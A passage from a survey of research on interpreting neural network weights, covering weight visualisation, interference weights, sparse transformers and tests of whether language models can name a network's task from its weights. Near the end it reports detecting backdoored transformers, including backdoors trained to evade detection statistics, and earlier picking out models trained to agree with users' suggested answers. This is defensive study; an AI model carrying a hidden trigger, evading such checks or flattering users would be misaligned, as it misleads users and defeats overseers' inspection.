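where u measures fur and v measures a fine checkerboard pattern that never exceeds 1 in a photograph. The second term is zero for every photograph, so in practice the channel detects fur. But a computer that can change every pixel freely can raise v far above 1, where each further increase counts ten times as much as the same increase in u. The optimised image then shows a checkerboard. Every weight diagram that uses this image as a label is misleading, although the grids of weights are correct. Placing the photographs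 that excite the channel most beside the optimised image would expose the mistake.

### Reducing the weights to a few components

Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to show many weights at once. NMF approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few components. The table below shows an invented filter with three positions and four incoming channels. Two components, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), account for all twelve weights.

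| Position | Weights on the four channels | Amount of (2, 1, 0, 0) | Amount of (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 2, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |

Coloring one component red and the other green turns the filter into a single picture that changes from red on the left to green on the right. Voss and colleagues use three components, shown in red, green and blue. Such a picture shows how the weights vary across space but not what they respond to, so the components also need labels.

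The method works well for a family of units in InceptionV1 called high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture. Two components, one for fine texture and one for coarse, explain much of the weights of six such units. The units differ mainly in how they arrange the two components in space.

Components have drawbacks that single channels don't. One component can combine unrelated things. ReLU acts on units, not components, so components can't simply replace units in an account of what the network computes. If each unit has its own set of components, the resulting pictures are hard to combine into a description of the whole network.

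### Expanded weights

For units connected only indirectly, Voss and colleagues calculate expanded weights by multiplying the successive weight matrices and ignoring the nonlinear steps between them. If an earlier channel connects to unit A with a weight of −3, and A connects to a later unit with a weight of 2, the path through A contributes −6. The expanded weight from the channel to the later unit is the sum of the contributions from all such paths.

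Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the direct weights. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to black-and-white centres, and its five largest incoming weights all come from units that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these units together check for the absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights are also useful for skipping bottleneck layers, which reduce many channels to a few to save computation. Channels in a bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them helps little.

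Expanded weights across several layers tend to form smooth blobs that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues were unsure how to interpret these shapes. Part of the smoothness may simply result from multiplying filters. Applying the blur (1, 1) twice is equivalent to applying (1, 2, 1), and applying it three times is equivalent to (1, 3, 3, 1), which looks smoother still. Training makes most filters smooth whatever the task, so their products would be smooth too.

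Ignoring the nonlinear steps can also hide a real influence. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change in texture in either direction. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, as measured by units two layers back. One high-low frequency detector computes ReLU(L − R), a second computes ReLU(R − L), and a simplified boundary detector adds the two results.

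| L | R | ReLU(L − R) | ReLU(R − L) | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expanded weight from L is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the one from R is also 0. A picture of these weights would be blank, wrongly suggesting that the detector ignores fine texture, which is the only thing it depends on. The hand-made network for telling same from different also has this problem, because its four hidden units cancel in pairs, making all its expanded weights zero.

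The gradient for a single image avoids the cancellation. In the first row of the table, raising L raises the output and raising R lowers it, and in the second row the effects are reversed. Averaging over both rows gives zero again, so the two cases have to stay separate. Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the largest gradient any input can produce, or sorting the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. Both methods require running the network, so they don't use the weights alone.

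### Stripes from the architecture

With the red, green and blue colouring, nearly every filter in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 shows horizontal stripes. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) investigates the cause. The stripes also appear in the last convolutional layers of two other image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

Most modern vision models use global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of values with its average and so discards all information about position. AlexNet instead feeds its final convolutional layer into a fully connected layer with a separate weight for every position. *Weight Banding* reports that those weights vary strongly with height in the image, so AlexNet evidently uses vertical position too. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, Petrov and colleagues hypothesise that networks with pooling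 learn the stripes to preserve vertical information.

A column of four positions can show how a stripe could do this. Suppose one channel marks sky and another marks grass, with sky in the second position and grass in the third. A filter two rows high has weights of 1 on sky in its upper row and 1 on grass in its lower row, and a bias of −1.

| | Average of the sky channel | Average of the grass channel | Average output of the striped filter |
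|---|---|---|---|
| Sky directly above grass | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Grass directly above sky | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The filter fits into the column at three heights. With the sky on top, both weights match at one height, and the output there is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With the grass on top, at most one weight matches at any height, so the output is never above zero. Pooling the sky and grass channels directly would make the two images indistinguishable, but pooling after the striped filter preserves the difference. This may also explain why the stripes are horizontal. Photographs usually have a consistent top and bottom, while a mirror image of a car is still a car, so distinguishing left from right is less useful for classification.

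The standard versions of all four networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so the task can't explain why only three have stripes. AlexNet, the one without stripes, differs from the others in more than its pooling, but there is a plausible mechanism by which pooling could produce stripes. Two pooled networks trained on different sets of upright photographs should therefore both be expected to have stripes, even if the stripes look like landscapes.

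### Writing the weights by hand

The work on InceptionV1 also produced an unusually demanding test of whether researchers understood what they saw. In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in such networks respond to meaningful properties of images. *Curve Detectors* used curves to try to settle the question because they are only a modest step from edges, which most researchers already accepted that neurons detect, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

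A unit can detect curves by combining the outputs of detectors for short lines. An arch, for example, rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. A simplified arch detector has a weight of 1 on rising lines at the left, flat lines in the middle and falling lines at the right, and a weight of −1 on falling lines at the left and rising lines at the right. An arch gives a sum of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A flat line gives only 1, from the middle, and an upside-down arch gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a bias of −1 and ReLU, the unit responds only to the arch of these three shapes.

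*Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out the curve-detection algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then built a new network with every weight set by hand. The hand-written neurons responded to artificial curves approximately as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

This test is much stronger evidence than a plausible caption under a weight diagram, because a gap in the explanation would leave a weight that nobody knew how to set. Matching responses alone wouldn't prove that the two networks work the same way, since very different weights can produce the same output, so the argument also depends on the researchers having taken the rules from the trained weights. However, the test reveals little about the task the network was trained on. Curves are useful for recognising almost anything, so a network trained on other labels could well contain the same circuit.

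### Interference weights

Voss and colleagues usually looked at the largest weights and said they didn't know how much the many small ones mattered. Later work on language models found a problem with the large weights too. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its layers appear to represent many more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than they have neurons. They can do this if each feature is a pattern of activity over many neurons and only a few features are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. The patterns overlap, which creates weights between unrelated features.

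Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study these interference weights in networks that must copy their inputs through a hidden layer that is too small. Five features and two hidden units are enough to show the effect. Training can place the features at equal angles around a circle, 72° apart. If W holds their directions, each of length 1, the output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

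The entries of WᵀW are virtual weights, which connect features directly but are not stored in the network. Each is the cosine of the angle between two features. A feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Copying the features requires only the weights of 1, and the other weights cause interference.

A bias of −0.31 on every output removes the interference when only one feature is present. If feature 1 has the value 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and the other four are zero. But if features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, both their outputs are 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 even though it is absent. The output is then wrong for all three features, so compression is worthwhile only if features are rarely present together.

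Olah and colleagues trained a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice with different seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing seeds can therefore help to identify interference, as well as provide a baseline for comparing tasks. The comparison was easy here because both networks had the same labelled inputs and outputs. In a real hidden layer, one would have to match the features between networks first.

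Size alone does not reliably distinguish useful weights from interference weights. In another toy model, in which features also had to influence one another, the two overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues consider two better definitions of interference. It could be the difference between the virtual weights and those that an uncompressed network would learn, or any weight whose removal does not increase the loss. Applying either definition to a large model takes a lot of computation. The researchers published these results as an informal note and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

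### A large weight that only does harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer and 2.9 million weights, and the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary have to share 256 dimensions. It can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a possible next token is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

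The damage can be calculated. Suppose that a virtual weight w adds w to the score of one token, and that the model gives this token a probability p. If some other token comes next, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)),

which is negative for any positive w, so removal improves the prediction. If the token does come next, removal also adds w to the loss. For "utions" this never happens, so the weight can only do harm. With w = 3 and p = 0.0001, for example, removing it would lower the loss by about 0.0001 nats each time "IN" occurs (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

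The harm is tiny because other parts of the model make "utions" very improbable. Turner and colleagues measure how much a weight matters by its effectiveness, an estimate of how far it shifts the predicted probabilities. For a direct weight w from one token to another with probability p, each occurrence contributes ½w²p(1 − p). This is 0.00045 when w = 3 and p = 0.0001, but 0.105, over 200 times as much, when w = 1 and p = 0.3. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "E" second, behind "T".

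Large weights can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to the East Asian full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, which are useful predictions. But a feature that fires on new lines in computer code has its largest positive incoming weights from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on where the line is, and a second path through attention almost exactly cancels this input. The first path's weights therefore show an influence that barely exists, which is the opposite of the boundary detector's error.

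Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, one for every pair of features or tokens.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing weights by size did far more damage. Even after removing 85%, about 50 million virtual weights are left to interpret, while the original model had only 2.9 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them would probably not reduce the number much further. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is to describe the model with different features. Similarly, the weights of the arithmetic networks looked like noise until researchers found the right coordinates.

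### Training a network to have few weights

Another approach is to prevent most connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance.

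The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later in the network uses the first channel to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

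Gao and colleagues tested the circuit for closing lists in Python more strictly, by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If each bracket counts as 1, a simple list with one bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment made it write two closing brackets after a simple list.

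Finding these circuits mostly required knowing the task. The string circuit's four main components have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They think this is unlikely for the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections and whose other components add 1,217.

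Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Among models of equal total size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and prediction, but keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that a change to a channel in the sparse model could be translated into a change to the dense one. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark, but they describe these results as preliminary.

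Drori's replication, which Turner and colleagues cite, found that the small, interpretable circuits in sparse models could also be unfaithful to what the model computes. The correct predictions about brackets are good evidence that one circuit is faithful, but not that the circuits for the other 19 tasks are.

### Testing weights one at a time

Gao and colleagues chose a task first and then looked for its circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model normally processes. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote short rules for when the weight matters, each as a small Python program.

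To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, those places account for only 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the other places account for at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'" recovered the whole effect.

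| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and differ in whether training forced most weights to zero. In the first column, more than a tenth of the weights in the dense models seemed to have a clear role until the researchers checked the rules on more text, which is a reason to be cautious about captions in general.

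The ranking of the models was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, but the percentages differed by up to about 30 points. The rules also cover only nearby tokens and can't express meaning or long-range context, so the method may miss some weights' roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that it is possible to know when a weight matters without knowing what it computes.

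### Weights compared with the circuit for one sentence

For dense models, researchers often avoid interference by tracing which features influence one another on a particular sentence. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared a circuit of this kind with one derived from weights. It used transcoders, which approximate a layer with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The influence of one feature on another in a later layer is then roughly the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed virtual weight.

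The main example is a feature in layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". On the sentence fragment "The team completed all", the strongest contributions came from the word itself (8.91) and from a feature in layer 18 (8.03). The connection to the layer 18 feature was visible in the weights, as was a connection to layer 16 that also appeared in the sentence's circuit. But as with "IN" and "utions", the largest weight from a token was not the one that mattered. The tokens with the largest direct weights to the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it.

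Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore added a check to their method for describing features from weights. For each feature, they collect the tokens whose direct weights stand out statistically, add those inherited from strongly connected earlier features, and run each token through the model on its own. Only tokens that activate the feature remain in its description, which leaves some features with no description.

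| Model | Features with a description that passed the check |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

Descriptions that passed were generally about as good as, or better than, those based on text that activates the feature, but they more often missed some of the feature's uses. The middle layers of Gemma and Llama had the fewest features with passing descriptions, because many features there respond only in a specific context.

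The check can also reject a connection that may be real. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B responds to Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong weight from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so the method drops the connection. The connection might still matter when the words occur inside a program, but testing this requires giving the model a program as input.

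## Can the task be named from the weights alone?

Researchers who interpret weights usually know the task already, so they can easily find patterns that fit it. In a picture of the weights, a curved bright patch may look like the top stroke of a 5 to someone who expects digits, or like a collar to someone who expects clothing, and the picture doesn't rule out either reading.

In a blind test, the reader is given the weights and has to name the task before learning what it was. A mistaken interpretation then shows up as a wrong answer. Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network would be a hard case, because a reader who relied on its bar-shaped weights would probably answer "finding edges".

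### Controls for a blind test

A score needs a chance level. Suppose a test uses four networks, each trained on a different game, with five attempts per network, and the reader passes a game by naming it at least three times. Someone who guesses among the four games passes a given one with probability

10(¼)³(¾)² + 5(¼)⁴(¾) + (¼)⁵ = 0.104,

and passes three or more of the four with probability 0.004. This assumes that the five guesses are independent. If the reader settles on one guess per network and repeats it five times, the second probability rises to 0.05. Five attempts on one network are therefore weaker evidence than one attempt on each of five separately trained networks. A reader who always answers "Breakout" also gets a perfect score on the Breakout network, so one has to count how often that answer comes up for the other networks.

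The second control is a set of untrained networks with the same number of inputs and outputs as the trained ones. A reader who confidently names a task for one of them must be relying on something other than what training put into the weights.

The third control is a copy of each trained network with its hidden units reordered. Because reordering is a weight symmetry, the answer should stay the same.

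### Classifiers trained on thousands of networks

Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's architecture and weights together determine its output for every input. The weights must therefore contain information about what the network computes, but whether a reader can extract it is an open question. Atkinson proposes training a second network to extract it, and notes that much earlier work of this kind predicted training settings and test accuracy.

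For *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small convolutional image classifiers and saved each one's weights at 20 points during training, for a total of 320,000 snapshots. They chose each network's training settings at random, including which of five image datasets it learned from. They then trained other classifiers to predict these settings from the weights.

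Three thousand of the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each. A deep classifier given all the weights of one of these networks predicted every setting tested, except the batch size, with fairly high accuracy. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't state the numbers. A much simpler linear classifier did almost as well on several settings, using only summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean, the variance and the extreme values.

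| Setting | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Where the linear classifier found most evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | about 20% | Extreme differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters |
| Optimiser | 3 | about 33% | Biases of the convolutional layers |
| Nonlinear function | 4 | about 25% | Running averages kept by the normalisation steps in the last layers |
| Method of setting the starting weights | 4 | about 25% | No particular kind of weight |

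A separate classifier was given only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in a network, about 5% of the total on average, and still did far better than guessing. The dataset was generally harder to identify than the initialisation method, activation function or optimiser.

Eilertsen and colleagues drew the training settings at random, so the dataset classifier could not identify a dataset just by detecting, say, an optimiser that was always used with it. Discarding networks that had failed to learn may have reintroduced some association between settings and datasets, since certain settings fail more often on harder datasets. Still, the dataset itself seems to leave a trace in the weights, whereas the empty filters in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey may come from surplus capacity and regularisation.

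It is less clear whether that trace comes from the task. Large differences between neighbouring weights make a filter respond strongly to edges, and Eilertsen and colleagues link this to the statistics of the training images. Two of the five datasets, MNIST and SVHN, also share the task of naming digits from 0 to 9, but MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. A classifier that distinguishes networks trained on MNIST from those trained on SVHN has therefore identified the images. It would have to distinguish networks trained on the same images with different labels to show that it can identify the task.

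Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) mapped 13,000 of these networks in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*. They listed each network's weights in order of depth, cut the list into 32 equal stretches and made a 32-bin histogram of each. A standard projection method then placed networks with similar histograms close together on a flat map.

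The map's distinct clusters largely follow the training recipe, especially how the starting weights were set. Within one cluster, two networks trained on MNIST had similar histograms, but one was 99.0% accurate and the other 19.6%. A histogram also discards the arrangement of the weights. For example, the row (−1, 0, 1) is an edge detector, and the row (0, 1, −1) has the same histogram but detects a different pattern. Similar positions on the map therefore don't show that two networks learned the same thing, or that both learned anything useful.

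### When an equivalent copy changes the answer

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much weight classifiers depend on arbitrary features of the weights. Each of their networks stores a single picture and outputs the brightness at any given position. The classifier has to name which of six kinds of shape the picture shows, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

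After training the classifiers, Cha and colleagues reordered the ReLU units of 120 test networks and rescaled each unit by a power of two between 1/16 and 16, which left the stored pictures unchanged.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy on original weights | Accuracy on equivalent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| The units as an unordered set | 96.7% | 20.0% |
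| Statistics after normalising every unit | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| All weights, normalised and sorted | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| The network's output at 81 positions | 100% | 100% |

The classifier in the second row ignores the order of units by design, so its collapse must come from the rescaling. A test that used only reordered copies would have missed this weakness. Training the classifier on rescaled and reordered copies helped considerably with shapes, but with handwritten digits such copies still changed 38% of its answers.

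Accuracy alone can hide such changes. In networks that store small photographs and use a sine as their nonlinear function, rewriting the weights in an exactly equivalent form changed 22.0% of a classifier's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8% to 54.4%. Many of the changed answers went from one wrong label to another or from wrong to right. A blind test should therefore also report how many answers differ between the original and the copy.

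The last two rows of the table are relevant to reading pictures of weights. The normalised and sorted weights determine the output at every position, so they contain at least as much information as the 81 outputs, but the linear classifier could use much less of it. With handwritten digits, Cha and colleagues gave a more flexible classifier all the hidden responses and outgoing weights, and it reached 38.7% accuracy. When they combined the same numbers into the network's output before classifying, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A person looking at pictures of hidden weights faces the harder version of this task, because the picture stored in the network appears only after adding up the contributions of dozens of units.

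### Four Atari games

A general-purpose language model can also identify a network's task from its weights, without any training on weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT described several such tests in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of four small game-playing networks as text, and it named all four games.

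Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study later that month with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. He trained four networks to play Atari games by trial and error. The inputs to each network are the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which hold quantities such as the position of a ball. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and 18 outputs, one for each joystick action. Because all four share this architecture, the game can't be identified from a network's shape.

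The prompt contained all 13,586 weights, a description of the inputs and outputs, and a statement that the network had learned an Atari game. It listed no candidate games and allowed Claude to answer that the weights were untrained. Claude had no tools for calculation. Kundu wrote down the pass mark before the first attempt. To pass for a game, Claude had to name it in at least three of the five attempts on its network and in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other networks.

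| Game | Correct, original weights | Correct, reordered copy | Average confidence | Game score after training (random play) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.56 | 27.5 (1.45) |
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.84 | −0.97 (−20.3) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.17 | 908.8 (272.3) |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.65 | 28.7 (0) |

Claude passed the test for three games. One in four is a high estimate of chance, because Claude could have named any of 60 or more Atari games. Claude also identified both untrained networks as untrained. It failed on Ms. Pac-Man, but that network had learned something, since it scored more than three times as much as random play.

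Every correct answer relied on which actions the output layer favours and which few bytes have unusually large weights into the first hidden layer. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the output bias was positive for every action that includes "up". For Breakout and Pong, Claude matched the numbers of the heavily weighted bytes to its memory of published lists of what each byte means.

Kundu distinguishes reading the weights from recalling facts about the game. Claude found the bytes with large weights by reading, which Kundu confirmed by calculating the overall size (norm) of each byte's outgoing weights, a figure Claude never saw. But it had to recall that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the important bytes, but it recalled no list that matched them, and its most common answer was Breakout. So Claude could tell from the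 weights which inputs mattered to the network, but in two of the three successful cases, naming the game depended largely on outside knowledge.

As Kundu acknowledges, the reordered copies were a weak control for this kind of reader, because reordering the hidden units does not change the length of a byte's weight vector. For example, the weights (3, −1, 2) into three hidden units might become (2, 3, −1), but the length would still be √14. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit would not change the length either. He suggests reordering the input bytes and telling the reader, which would leave the reading step possible but make the remembered lists useless. Retraining with another seed would also be a useful check, since he trained only one network per game.

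### Familiar answers

The shape of a network can strongly influence the answer, as a second set of Kundu's networks shows. He trained policies for four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and outputs to give all four the same shape. He mistakenly chose eight inputs and four outputs, which is the shape of LunarLander, one of the four problems. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With a new shape of ten inputs and five outputs, 21 of 28 answers wrongly named another benchmark that has this shape. The other seven mentioned unused inputs or padding, and all seven were correct.

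Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, similarly tried to separate reading from recall at the network's output. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, again without tools. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10's classes, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. The output weights reflect this grouping, because several hidden units raise the outputs for one group and lower those for the other.

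Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly identified the new group but named its members by the usual numbering, so it labelled output 2 as the bird when it was the aeroplane.

| CIFAR-10 network | Its accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Vehicles moved to other outputs | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
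| Weights shuffled within each array | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

The correct answer in the first row is weak evidence, because Claude gave the same answer for the shuffled weights and for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that classifies animal photographs. Most of these answers come from single runs, but they would fail a specificity check like Kundu's.

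The shuffled network also suggests that untrained networks are too easy a control. Claude identified all ten of Kundu's untrained networks, often by recognising the exact range of values that a common software library uses for starting weights, which requires no knowledge of any task. Shuffling a trained network's weights destroys what the network computes but keeps the weights' overall distribution, so the network can't be identified by that starting range.

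### Allowing computation on the weights

In two later experiments, Kundu gave Claude a Python environment where it could calculate anything from the weights but could not run the network on inputs. Both these experiments and their counterparts in the original study used language models.

One test used three small models trained to predict the next character of Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. Kundu removed the layers that connect the model to actual characters. Claude had to name the language and find the copying heads. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current character and copy what followed it. Claude included the correct copying head in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. But it also answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers are no evidence that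 it could identify the language. It gave that answer even though its own calculations had shown that the Python model used a noticeably larger set of characters.

The other experiment used three pairs of models adapted from Google's Gemma, each with 270 million weights. One model in each pair had learned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, and the other to answer correctly. Claude made two attempts on each pair and picked the model that had learned to agree all six times. The chance of six independent guesses all being right is 1 in 64, but both attempts on each pair used the same reasoning. If each pair counts as one guess, the chance is 1 in 8.

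Claude had multiplied the weights of each attention head by the vocabulary weights and found that late heads in one model copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" more strongly. This explanation is plausible, but the heads Claude named failed Kundu's test of whether they attend much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. Heads that fail this test could still play a role in copying, and Kundu didn't remove them to see what would happen. Claude may therefore have chosen correctly without finding the mechanism. When it could also see where the heads attend on sentences it had written, it named different heads, and all of them passed the test.

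| Question | GPT-6 Astra, original study | Claude Opus 5.5, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which game? | 4 of 4 games, one attempt each | 3 of 4 games, 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does an image generator draw? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which heads copy? | Exact in all 3 models | Correct head included in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Which model is agreeable? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

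The two models can't be ranked from these results because the set-ups differ. The games in the original study have grid inputs, so a unit's first-layer weights form a small map of the board. According to Ahmed, the prompt also labelled what each input channel represented, such as the player or the obstacles. With those labels, the weights are close to a labelled picture, whereas console memory has no spatial layout. In the test with the agreeable models, Kundu supplied the vocabulary weights, and it is unclear whether Astra had them.

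Takehi and colleagues released their logs and described their results as preliminary, but they made few attempts per question and reported neither grading rules nor controls. Still, a fixed habit, such as Claude's habit of answering "English", can't easily explain Astra's six correct languages, because the right answer differed between models.

Other language models vary widely in this ability. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes ten reading tasks in a larger benchmark and does not allow the reader to run the network. Any run that the monitoring software flagged for breaking the rules scored 0. The tasks range from naming the environment in which a small network trained to locating copying heads. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.470. *WeightBench* can regenerate the networks with new seeds and reordered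 hidden dimensions to prevent memorisation, though all reported runs used one seed. The averages combine very different questions, so they aren't success rates for naming a task.

### Training a language model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model for this purpose, starting from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights. They fed it the weights of tiny transformers as numerical vectors instead of text. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting its embeddings, and sorts short sequences into ten classes by a randomly chosen rule.

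The first goal was to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. Qwen learned to multiply a weight matrix by a list of numbers, but when it had to compute a whole block of hidden units in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The block's output is

h + m(h),

where h is its input and m(h) is the part that depends on the block's weights. A classifier that uses h alone and ignores those weights gets 45.1%, so Qwen had apparently learned this shortcut.

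Kabra and colleagues then split the computation into five passes, each multiplying by one set of weights. Ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions, added the biases and combined the results. This method reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers that Qwen had not seen in training. Qwen could therefore use the weights it was given, but the code supplied the order of the steps, which is a large part of any explanation of how the transformer works.

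In the second stage, Qwen was trained to answer 17 fixed questions about weights, such as whether a model has dead neurons. The training examples included transformers with deliberate but harmless faults. Qwen was then tested on a new task, distinguishing ordinary transformers from ones with a backdoor (a hidden rule that produces an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger token appears).

The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen transformer with a backdoor is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The trained reader reached 0.93 on backdoors with the trigger in the first position and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor.

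| Kind of backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made statistic of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Trained to evade known statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.774 | 0.445 |

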